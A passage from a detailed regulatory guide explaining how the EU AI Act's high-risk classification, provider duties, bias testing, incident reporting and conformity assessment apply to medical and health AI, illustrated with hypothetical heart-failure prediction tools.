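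Point 5(c) may also apply to makers of general health tools. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that the entry could cover health risk scores that reach insurers' underwriters, if that use is foreseeable and the provider has not excluded it. The firm that sells version A, the heart failure model for doctors, should therefore explicitly exclude insurance use in its instructions and sales material.

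### Emergency calls, dispatch and triage

Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, or sets priorities for dispatching them. It ends with the words "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which literally refer to dispatching a triage system and make little sense. The European Commission repeats this wording in its list of covered uses, but in its examples, the listed use is sorting patients by urgency, which is almost certainly what lawmakers meant.

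The high-risk examples include software that assigns a level of urgency to calls to 112, the EU's emergency number, and an AI assistant that monitors a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a human handles it. Software that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out relevant keywords is outside the entry, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. But if the supplier made the software highlight "chest pain" in red as urgent, it would be classifying calls.

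AI that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that rates how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help is also high-risk. The entry does not cover scheduling ordinary appointments or estimating healing times to manage hospital beds.

Forecasting falls under point 5(d) only if the provider specifically intends the system to decide when or where to send emergency services. Version D, which forecasts bed needs by region, does not do that or evaluate anyone's eligibility under point 5(a), so it is not high-risk under either point.

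### Biometric and border uses

Point 1(b) of Annex III covers AI that infers sensitive characteristics from biometric data and sorts people accordingly. Article 5 bans some of these inferences, such as those about sexual orientation, but not those about health. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. The Commission also counts heartbeats and recordings of heart or brain activity as possible sources of biometric data.

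Osborne Clarke advises developers of tools that stage Parkinson's disease or detect dementia from such signals to check this entry carefully. If applied consistently, the European Commission's reading would also cover AI that detects an abnormal rhythm in a heart tracing. Lawmakers probably did not mean to list ordinary diagnosis as a biometric use, but the wording allows that reading because the AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require that the data identify anyone. The question matters most for class I devices and hospitals' in-house software, which are usually not classed as high-risk under the Act's product rules.

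Two other entries occasionally matter in health. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise patients by comparing their faces with a database. It does not cover checks that a patient is who they claim to be. Point 7(b) covers AI that public authorities use to assess a health risk posed by someone entering a member state, so a tool that scores travellers' infection risk at the border could be high-risk.

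### Exceptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The European Commission's online copy of the article sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate forms.
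- It improves the result of human work that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks applications does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than a preparatory task. A provider cannot meet the conditions by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission assesses the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

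Small differences in design can therefore change how a system is classified. A chatbot that gives a case handler general references to benefits law is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's case is high-risk. The table lists some of the European Commission's other health examples.

| Annex III entry | High-risk | Outside the entry | Inside the entry but exempt |
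|---|---|---|---|
| 5(a) Public benefits and services | Distributing limited home-care hours | Choosing which office should assess an application | Summarising medical reports for a case handler who also reviews them |
| 5(c) Life and health insurance | Reviewing the risks of life insurance applicants | Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | No example given |
| 5(d) Emergencies | Ranking patients in an emergency department | Scheduling medical appointments | Showing first responders where casualties are and their body temperature |

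The example of medical summaries is generous, because any summary involves choosing what to leave out, and the European Commission says elsewhere in the draft that labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The exemption depends on the case handler reading the relevant parts of the original reports, which a busy case handler may stop doing. A provider that relies on this example should design the tool so that the original reports are easy to check.

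The exceptions do not apply if the system profiles people. Profiling, as defined in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health. Predicting an individual's health is a form of evaluation, so most AI that does this is ineligible for the exceptions, however small its role in the decision. Sorting people by age or sex, or translating an application, is not necessarily profiling.

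A provider that claims an exception must document its assessment before releasing the system and must register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, identify the Annex III entry that applies and the exception the provider relies on, and show why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can demand the document and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

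The European Commission had proposed to abolish this registration. Lawmakers kept it in the Digital Omnibus, but the form no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of member states where the system is available. A hospital or patient group can therefore look up which exception a provider claims, but not the reasons for the claim.

These duties apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III. A provider that concludes its system's use is not listed has nothing to register under this rule, so it has a reason to argue this rather than claim an exception.

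### Classifying version B

Version B is high-risk under point 5(a). The health authority is a public authority, the people it scores are natural persons, and home monitoring for heart failure is a healthcare service. The authority uses the scores to decide who gets a place, which amounts to granting or denying the service. The European Commission's closest example is the distribution of limited home-care hours, where the system only sets priorities among people who are already eligible.

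A provider could argue that home monitoring is a useful extra, not an "essential" service. This argument is weak where monitoring could keep patients out of hospital, but it might succeed for a small pilot that duplicates ordinary care. Having a panel of nurses confirm each decision would not help the provider's case, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

No exception applies either, because Version B profiles people by using health records to predict each person's risk of hospital admission. Even without the rule on profiling, the exceptions for procedural and preparatory tasks would not cover a score that determines someone's place in the queue.

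If the provider describes version B as finding patients who would benefit from monitoring, and the authority offers all of them a place, point 5(a) may no longer apply. But that description would make version B more likely to count as a medical device, while stressing its administrative purpose would make point 5(a) more likely to apply. Version B could avoid high-risk status only if it did not influence access to the service and was either not a medical device or a device that did not need assessment by a notified body.

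### Screening invitations and entitlement to screening

The European Commission gives two examples about preventive care. A system that suggests personalised invitations to screening, such as mammograms, is high-risk if it also evaluates whether people are eligible. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access.

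Many real programmes would fall between the two. Suppose every woman aged 50 to 69 in a region is entitled to breast screening, and an AI system ranks them by predicted cancer risk to set the order of invitations. The ranking determines whether a woman is invited this spring or next year, but not whether she is entitled to screening.

Lawyers could disagree about this case. A provider would point out that the entry mentions eligibility and the granting of services, but not invitations or priority, and that an invitation takes nothing away from a woman who can still book for herself. A supervisory authority would reply that ranking for invitations is prioritising, which the European Commission expressly rules out in its second example. It could also cite the home-care example, in which priority alone makes the system high-risk.

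Whether the system is high-risk should depend on whether screening places are scarce. If the region can screen only half of the women this year, the ranking effectively grants the service to some and postpones it for others, so the provider should treat the system as high-risk. If there is room for everyone and the ranking only determines who gets an extra reminder, the provider has the better argument that the system is not high-risk. But the proviso about influencing access is so broad that a cautious provider would not rely on that argument without written limits on how the authority may use the list.

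The dispute will not matter if the software is also a medical device that a notified body must assess, because it is then high-risk regardless of how the authority sends out its invitations. A tool that predicts a woman's risk of cancer from her own data may well be such a device.

### When a system meets both tests

Emergency triage is the clearest example of how the two tests overlap. Software that ranks patients by urgency based on their symptoms can be a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body and also fall under point 5(d). In one passage, the European Commission says that such a device is "also" high-risk as a product, which implies that both classifications apply, but in another it seems to reserve the listed use for triage systems that are not medical devices.

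Osborne Clarke reads the draft as allowing a system to be classified as both a high-risk product and a listed use. That is the better view because Article 6(2) covers listed uses "in addition to" high-risk products. The amended Article 43(3) also covers systems that are both, and sends them through the assessment procedure in product law. The maker of a triage tool that is not a medical device can assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only listed uses for which the Act may require an outside assessor.

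If a device that is high-risk as a product also has a listed use, a public hospital may have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. This duty does not apply to systems that are high-risk only as products. An exception under Article 6(3) would remove only the listed-use classification, so the device would still be high-risk.

The starting date is less clear for a system that is both a listed use and a product. The requirements start eight months earlier for listed uses than for products, and lawmakers did not say which date applies when a system is both. A provider could argue for the later date, because the assessment takes place under device law and the extra time was meant for products. But the earlier date applies to any system "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2)", with no exception for devices. Until the European Commission or a court settles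 the question, the maker of a triage device, or of a version B that is also a device, should plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

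## Meeting the provider's duties from design to incident reporting

The provider of a high-risk AI system must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, run a quality management system under Article 17, monitor the system after release under Article 72 and report serious incidents under Article 73. The firm behind version A, the heart failure model for doctors, already does much of this work to get its medical device certificate. The firm behind version B, which a health authority uses to allocate home monitoring, may have to start from nothing if its software is not a device, and its deadline comes eight months earlier.

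### One file and one quality system for both laws

Article 8(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 8*, allows the provider of an AI medical device to build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the files and procedures that device law already requires. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for the quality management system. But Article 11(2) requires the provider of a high-risk AI medical device to draw up a single set of technical documents that covers both laws.

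None of these provisions removes a requirement. The maker of version A would add an entry to its existing risk file, which already lists the danger that a falsely low score delays treatment. The new entry would cover a lower detection rate in a minority group, with the likely cause, the right at stake, the control measure and the test that checks it. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on applying these provisions. That is a year before the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices.

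The table sets each duty beside its nearest equivalent in the MDR. The IVDR has similar provisions.

| Duty under the AI Act | What the provider must have on file | Nearest duty in the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, measures against them, test results | Risk management for safety and performance (Article 10(2), Annex I) |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Origin and preparation of the data, assumptions, bias checks, known gaps | Clinical evidence for the intended patients (Article 61), but no specific rules on training data |
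| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Everything listed in Annex IV of the AI Act | Technical documentation (Annexes II and III) |
| Logging (Article 12) | Description of the events that the system records | No general duty to log each use |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Instructions with accuracy, limitations and oversight measures | Instructions for use (Annex I, section 23) |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Assessment of the oversight measures needed | Reduction of errors in use (Annex I, section 5) |
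| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Metrics, test logs, signed reports, security measures | Reliability, performance and IT security of software (Annex I, section 17) |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written policies, procedures and instructions | Quality management system (Article 10(9)) |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Monitoring plan and the data collected under it | Surveillance plan and periodic reports (Articles 83 to 86) |
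| Incident reports (Article 73) | Reports, investigations, corrective action | Reports of serious incidents (Article 87) |

### Risk management and testing

The European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as a process that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It adds risks that appear in data collected once the system is on the market. The provider should remove risks through design where technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The MDR sets much the same order of preference, so experienced device makers will recognise the method.

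The AI Act's main addition to the risks a provider must manage is harm to fundamental rights. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, write that device regulators define safety as a condition in which a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Version A might pass that test easily, because it helps far more patients than it harms. But both the MDR and the AI Act also require the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable. Once discrimination counts as a hazard, a provider can no longer use a good average result to justify a high rate of missed cases in one group.

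The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, the provider cannot fix a hospital's shortage of nurses to act on the alerts, but it can state in the instructions what staffing the tool assumes.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. For version A, the firm might require the model to flag at least 80% of the patients who are later admitted, in every patient group on a written list. Setting the figure first stops the firm from picking a threshold that its results happen to meet. The firm must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If it trained version A only on adults, it should test the model on younger patients or clearly exclude them from the intended purpose.

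### Data governance

Developers use training data to fit a model, validation data to tune it and testing data to check it independently before release. Article 10 covers all three. For systems that do not learn from data, such as a set of hand-written clinical rules, it covers only the testing data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the provider's data management must cover where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what they are supposed to measure. The provider must look for and take measures against biases that could affect health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. No hospital's records could meet the standard in the Commission's non-binding summary above the article,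 which omits that qualification and asks for data "free of errors".

Device law has few rules on training data, so Article 10 of the AI Act will create the most new work for most device makers. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a firm can obtain and process a data set lawfully and still fail to comply with Article 10 because the data are not representative enough.

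Data sets must also reflect the setting where deployers will use the system. Khan and Saeed note that radiology and pathology software typically loses accuracy when used with scanners, laboratories and patients that differ from those in its training data. For version A, the equivalent problem is differences in record-keeping. If the hospitals that supplied the training data record every minor diagnosis because their payments depend on it, the model may underestimate risk in a country where doctors record only the main diagnosis.

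### A worked example: 28 cases out of 40

Suppose the firm tests version A on past records. It takes patients who were admitted for heart failure and counts how many the model flagged as high-risk. The proportion flagged is the detection rate, or sensitivity.

| Patient group | Admitted | Flagged by the model | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 83% to 87% |
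| Minority | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Both together | 1,040 | 878 | 84% | 82% to 86% |

The interval shows how far chance could have moved the result in a sample of that size. For small samples, the Wilson formula is a common choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.70, n is the number of cases, 40, and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The result is 0.68 plus or minus 0.14, or about 55% to 82%.

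The firm would miss the problem if it checked only the overall figure, since 84% passes its threshold of 80%. The model very probably works less well for the minority group, because the same method gives an interval of about 3 to 31 percentage points for the gap between the groups, but the size of the gap is still unclear. A gap of 3 points might be tolerable, whereas a detection rate of 55% would mean that the model misses nearly half of the patients it is supposed to find.

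The firm therefore cannot claim that version A meets its threshold in the minority group. The test has not proved that the model fails either, because the interval extends above 80%, but the provider must demonstrate compliance. However, a firm that compares twenty groups should expect about one gap of this kind by chance, which is another reason to list the groups before testing.

More cases would narrow the interval. Estimating a rate near 70% to within 5 points takes about 320 admitted patients. If one patient in ten is admitted, the firm needs records from about 3,200 people in the minority group. It may have to get them from several hospitals, and Article 10(3) allows data sets to meet the quality criteria in combination. The firm also has to identify who belongs to the group, and a new Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

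While it gathers these records, the firm should examine each of the 12 missed patients. Perhaps they had fewer blood tests on file, or their doctors recorded symptoms in free text that the model does not process. If the firm changes the model, it should test the new version on fresh cases, because it has already used these 40 to find the fault.

Releasing version A with a warning in the instructions is the weakest option, since Article 9 puts design changes ahead of information. Excluding the minority group from the intended purpose would make the statistics look better but deny those patients the tool, which may itself be discriminatory.

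A representative sample would not have prevented this. If the minority group makes up 4% of the model's intended patients, 40 cases in 1,040 is very close to the right share but still too few to measure the model's performance in that group well. Providers should therefore plan separately for the makeup of the whole test set and the number of cases in each group.

### Choosing what the model predicts

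Comparing detection rates works only if the outcome is the right one to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial algorithm that predicted the wrong one. American health systems used it to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses, a purpose close to that of version B.

The study compared the algorithm's scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically referred anyone who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

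The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted future health care costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The bias came from using cost as a measure of need. The health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients put forward from 18% to 47%. They then worked with the developer to retrain the algorithm on a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%.

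The study's numbers do not transfer to Europe, because it concerns one product and one hospital in a country where access to care depends heavily on insurance, but the same mechanism applies. Version B predicts hospital admission, and people who live far from a hospital or avoid doctors may be very ill without being admitted. Article 10(2)(d) requires the provider to set out its assumptions about what its data measure. The firm behind version B should write down why it treats admission as a sign of need, then check that assumption against other data, such as deaths at home or laboratory results.

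Later audits have found bias in newer kinds of medical AI. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, and the models gave more than 1.7 million answers. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. For some groups of patients labelled as LGBTQIA+, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

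Developers have since replaced the models in that audit, but the method is still useful, especially for small groups. Because each case is its own comparison, a provider can test whether a label changes the output without finding hundreds of patients from the group. The method cannot show whether the model misses real patients whose records differ in other ways, so it can only supplement the count of detected cases.

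Testing one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models that read chest X-rays on five data sets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the models underdiagnosed disadvantaged groups, with even higher rates of underdiagnosis in groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as Black women. Combining characteristics makes the samples smaller, so a provider will have to choose the combinations for which it has a medical or social reason to expect a difference.

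### Technical documentation

The provider must complete the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. As in a medical device file, these include a description of the product, its design and its risk management, along with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

Several required items go beyond what a device file usually contains. The provider must describe the training data and how it obtained and selected them, explain what the system is "designed to optimise for", report accuracy for specific groups, and justify its choice of performance metrics. Under these rules, the developer of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have had to state that it was optimised to predict healthcare costs. An assessor would then have had good reason to question whether this suited the intended purpose of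 finding the sickest patients.

### Logging

Article 12 has no real counterpart in the MDR. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the records must help identify new risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system in operation.

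Under the article, the provider of a medical system decides which events serve those purposes. Khan and Saeed suggest recording model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. That list is sensible for version A, but recording all of it creates a second store of health data that the firm and the hospital must protect. Logging a reference to the patient's record instead of a copy would reduce that problem.

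Article 19 sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs under the provider's control. If version A predicts admission within a year, six months is too short to tell whether a low score was wrong. The firm should keep its logs at least until the outcomes are known, as far as data protection law allows.

### Instructions and human oversight

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must therefore state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups. An honest entry for version A would report that the model detected 70% of admissions in the minority group, based on 40 cases,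 and that the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

The MDR already requires instructions for use, but for a different reader. Chakraborty and Setty observe that a "user" in the MDR is the person who operates the device, while a deployer under the AI Act can be a whole organisation. A cardiologist needs to know what a score of 0.6 means, and the hospital's IT department needs to know which hardware to provide and where the logs are, so the firm will probably write separate parts for each.

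Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

How to do this depends on what the system does. Chakraborty and Setty distinguish systems that predict, systems that recommend and systems that act on their own, such as an insulin pump that adjusts the dose from glucose readings. Version A only predicts, so its screen might show the main reasons for a score and flag missing test results. The insulin pump needs dose limits, alarms and a manual stop because nobody can approve every dose.

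Human oversight is better at catching false alarms than missed cases. If version A gives a healthy patient a high score, the doctor will look more closely and can dismiss the alarm. But a low score for a sick patient gives the doctor no reason to look further, and the patient goes home. Version A's provider therefore cannot use the doctor's involvement to justify a weak detection rate. Oversight of version B is also weak if a nurse has to confirm hundreds of allocations a day, so its provider should test how often nurses notice a wrong score.

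### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider must declare the level in the instructions and maintain it throughout the system's life. In practice, the provider will choose the level based on the state of the art and the harm that errors cause, and then justify it to an assessor.

Robustness means the system copes with errors and unexpected conditions. A laboratory might switch the units in which it reports a blood test for heart strain, changing every value by a constant factor. A robust version A would reject the implausible values rather than rescore every patient without warning. The MDR already requires reliable and secure software, so the firm should have a test for this. The AI Act also requires protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that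 mislead the model.

It also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's output affects the data it later learns from. Version A could create one by working well. If doctors treat the patients it flags, many of those patients will avoid hospital, and their records will show a high score without an admission. A model retrained on these records may learn that such patients are at low risk. The firm can reduce this error by recording which patients were treated because of a score and accounting for that when it retrains the model.

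The Digital Omnibus added Article 42(3), under which a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. This will not help the maker of version A, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the MDR or IVDR, but it could help the maker of version B if the software is not a medical device.

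### Quality management, suppliers and planned changes

A quality management system is the set of written procedures a firm uses to make sure it meets these duties every time. Article 17 lists procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring, incident reporting, record-keeping and staff responsibilities, among others. A device maker already has most of these and will mainly need to add data management procedures, which cover how staff collect, label, store and retire data sets.

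Many medical AI products run on a general-purpose model from another company. Khan and Saeed warn that this supplier may alter the model, changing how the medical product behaves without any action by the hospital. Article 25(4) requires the product's provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The European Union added AI models to the supplies listed in the article and made breaches punishable by fines. The provider should also negotiate advance notice of changes and the right to stay on an older version while it tests the new one.

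*From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) explains that device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm is designed to change, so it may later produce outputs that the regulator did not expect at approval. Annex IV of the AI Act lets a provider describe planned changes in advance, together with the tests that will keep the system compliant. A change that the initial assessment covers in this way is not a substantial modification. This makes the Act more useful for adaptive algorithms than Solaiman allows when he argues that its protections have little relevance to health care.

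The firm behind version A could therefore plan to retrain the model every year on new records and commit to releasing an update only if detection stays above 80% in every listed group. Adding stroke prediction would be outside the plan.

### Lighter paperwork for smaller firms

Smaller firms may submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. The Digital Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both groups must also stay within financial limits.

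SMEs may also simplify some parts of the quality management system, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. Before the amendment, only microenterprises could do so. Small mid-caps do not get this second concession, although under Article 17(2) every quality management system should be proportionate to the provider's size.

The simplified form will save providers of medical software a modest amount of work, because it replaces only the AI Act's part of the file. A five-person start-up selling version A still needs the full technical documentation under the MDR. The form also doesn't lower the standard of proof, so the start-up would have to find 320 patients, just as a multinational would. A public hospital that builds its own high-risk system will usually get no relief, because the EU's definition of an SME normally excludes bodies under public control.

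### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The MDR already requires surveillance of devices on the market, and the provider can merge the two monitoring plans. Device makers have traditionally relied heavily on complaints and incident reports. These will not reveal a slow decline in accuracy or a gap in accuracy between patient groups, because no individual doctor sees enough cases to notice.

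The plan for version A could compare scores with actual admissions every three months, separately for each listed group, and state in advance what result would trigger an investigation. Monitoring can also resolve questions the original test left open. If 40 hospitals each admit eight heart failure patients from the minority group in a year, the firm will have its 320 cases. But patients bear the risk in the meantime, so monitoring is a poor reason to release a model with a large suspected gap.

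All this depends on hospitals reporting outcomes to the firm, so the firm should settle that in the sales contract. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. Lawmakers replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The maker of version B will then have three months before its own rules start to apply, so it would be unwise to wait for the template before drafting a plan.

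### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table. The provider must report the incident to the authority in the member state where it happened, as soon as the provider establishes that the system is linked to the incident or is reasonably likely to be. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

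| Harm | Latest report under the AI Act | Must the maker of a medical device report it under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | No, device law applies |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | No, device law applies |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | Yes |
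| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | No |

The last column reflects Article 73(10), which limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Article 87 of the MDR already requires makers to report deaths and serious harm to health, with similar deadlines, so without this limit a firm would have to report the same death twice. No such limit applies to Version B if it is not a device, unless another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on its provider.

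One event can still require two reports. Suppose monitoring shows that version A detects only 55% of admissions among patients from an ethnic minority, and that one of these patients died after receiving a low score. The firm reports the death under the MDR. It must also decide whether the gap in detection breaches EU law against racial discrimination. That law covers health care and includes practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good reason. If the gap is a breach, the firm reports it under the AI Act. A firm that sells the same model in several countries may have only two days to report, because the breach could be a widespread infringement.

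Two days is very little time to answer such a difficult legal question, and the deadline may run from when a hospital notices the problem, before the provider has heard of it. The provider should require its customers to report suspected problems immediately. It can also submit an incomplete first report and complete it later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. For example, a firm that finds a fault in its model can warn hospitals to stop using it, but should not overwrite the faulty version before telling the authorities.

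Article 73(1) may not cover systems that public bodies build for themselves. It refers to systems "placed on the Union market", and an authority that develops version B for its own use puts it into service without placing it on the market. On a literal reading, the authority would have no duty to report, even though the people it scores face the same risks. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since Article 73(9) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service.

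The starting date is also confusing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts. The better reading is that providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until the high-risk rules apply to their systems. They can already set up their procedures using the draft guidance and reporting template that the European Commission published on 26 September 2025.

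## Getting a medical AI system certified while the rules are being revised

Before a high-risk AI system reaches the market, someone has to confirm that it meets the AI Act's requirements. For version A, the heart failure model for doctors, a notified body checks this while reviewing the software as a medical device. For version B, which a health authority uses to allocate home monitoring, the provider checks this itself, as long as the software is not a medical device.

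On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed a reform of device law that would probably stop most AI Act duties from applying directly to medical devices. The reform is not yet law, so manufacturers have to prepare for the current rules, which start to apply to devices in August 2028, while allowing for the possibility that they may change before then.

### One assessment for both laws

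The European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 43(3) in the Digital Omnibus. The maker of an AI medical device follows the MDR or IVDR assessment procedure, and the notified body checks the system against the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure. The new wording also covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17, which the old wording did not mention.

Article 43(3) applies parts of Annex VII, which sets out how a notified body examines an AI system. The body can see the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits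 the provider's quality management system.

Suppose the maker of version A submits the test in which the model flagged only 28 of 40 admitted patients from a minority group. The notified body could ask for those records, test the model on other patients and refuse a certificate until the maker has better evidence.

The notified body might not examine every product this closely. For class IIa devices, the MDR lets it check the technical files of a representative sample from each category. Lawmakers made the AI requirements "part of that assessment", which suggests that sampling covers those requirements too. But lawmakers did not address this, so a firm with five similar AI programs should keep all five files ready.

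| Task | Version A (medical device) | Version B (listed use, not a device) |
|---|---|---|
| Check the quality management system | Notified body | Provider |
| Check the technical file against the AI Act | Notified body | Provider |
| Run further tests before release if the provider's are inadequate | Notified body | No outside body |
| Audit the quality management system after release | Notified body | No routine outside audit |
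| Sign the EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking | Provider | Provider |
| Register the system in the AI Act's database | Not required | Provider |

### Which notified bodies may do the work

A notified body normally needs a designation under the AI Act to assess AI systems. Article 43(3) lets bodies that already hold a device designation start without one if the authority that designated them has checked their independence, professional competence and staff expertise against Article 31 of the AI Act. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

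It is unclear what happens to a body that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the deadline passes. Recital 18 says the interim power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a deadline for applying, with no end date for the power. Because a recital cannot override an article, the stronger argument is that the waiting body keeps the power, but a manufacturer that relied on this would be taking a risk. The deadline falls six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to devices, so firms seeking certification in the first half of 2028 would be safer using a body that is already designated.

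To speed up designation, lawmakers let a body that works under both the MDR and the IVDR apply only once and reuse its existing documents. The body can also submit a single application under device law and the AI Act, but only if device law provides for a joint procedure. The MDR and IVDR date from 2017 and contain no such procedure, so this option depends on the reform now under negotiation.

A notified body's designation may not cover every kind of AI. The new Annex XIV has codes for product laws and for types of technology. Version A would need a body with codes AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0201, for machine learning on structured data. If the model also read doctors' free-text notes, the body should have AIH 0203 as well. A product built on a generative model comes under AIH 0301.

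### Self-assessment for listed health uses

The provider of version B follows the internal procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act. It verifies its own quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity. Providers of insurance pricing tools and emergency triage software follow the same procedure if their products are not devices.

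Self-assessment costs less and avoids the wait for a notified body, but nobody outside the firm has to see the evidence before the system starts affecting people. A provider that chose a poor measure of need, such as the costs that the American algorithm predicted, could approve its own choice. The health authority should therefore ask for the test results when it buys the system.

Biometric uses have a stricter rule. The provider of a system that infers sadness from patients' voices may assess the system's compliance itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts. Until these cover all the requirements, the provider needs a notified body to do the assessment, even if the system is not a medical device.

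### Emergency use before the assessment is complete

Article 46 of the AI Act allows a national authority to temporarily authorise a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. In an urgent situation, such as an imminent threat to life, a civil protection authority can start using a system and request authorisation afterwards. It must stop using the system at once and discard the results if the request is refused.

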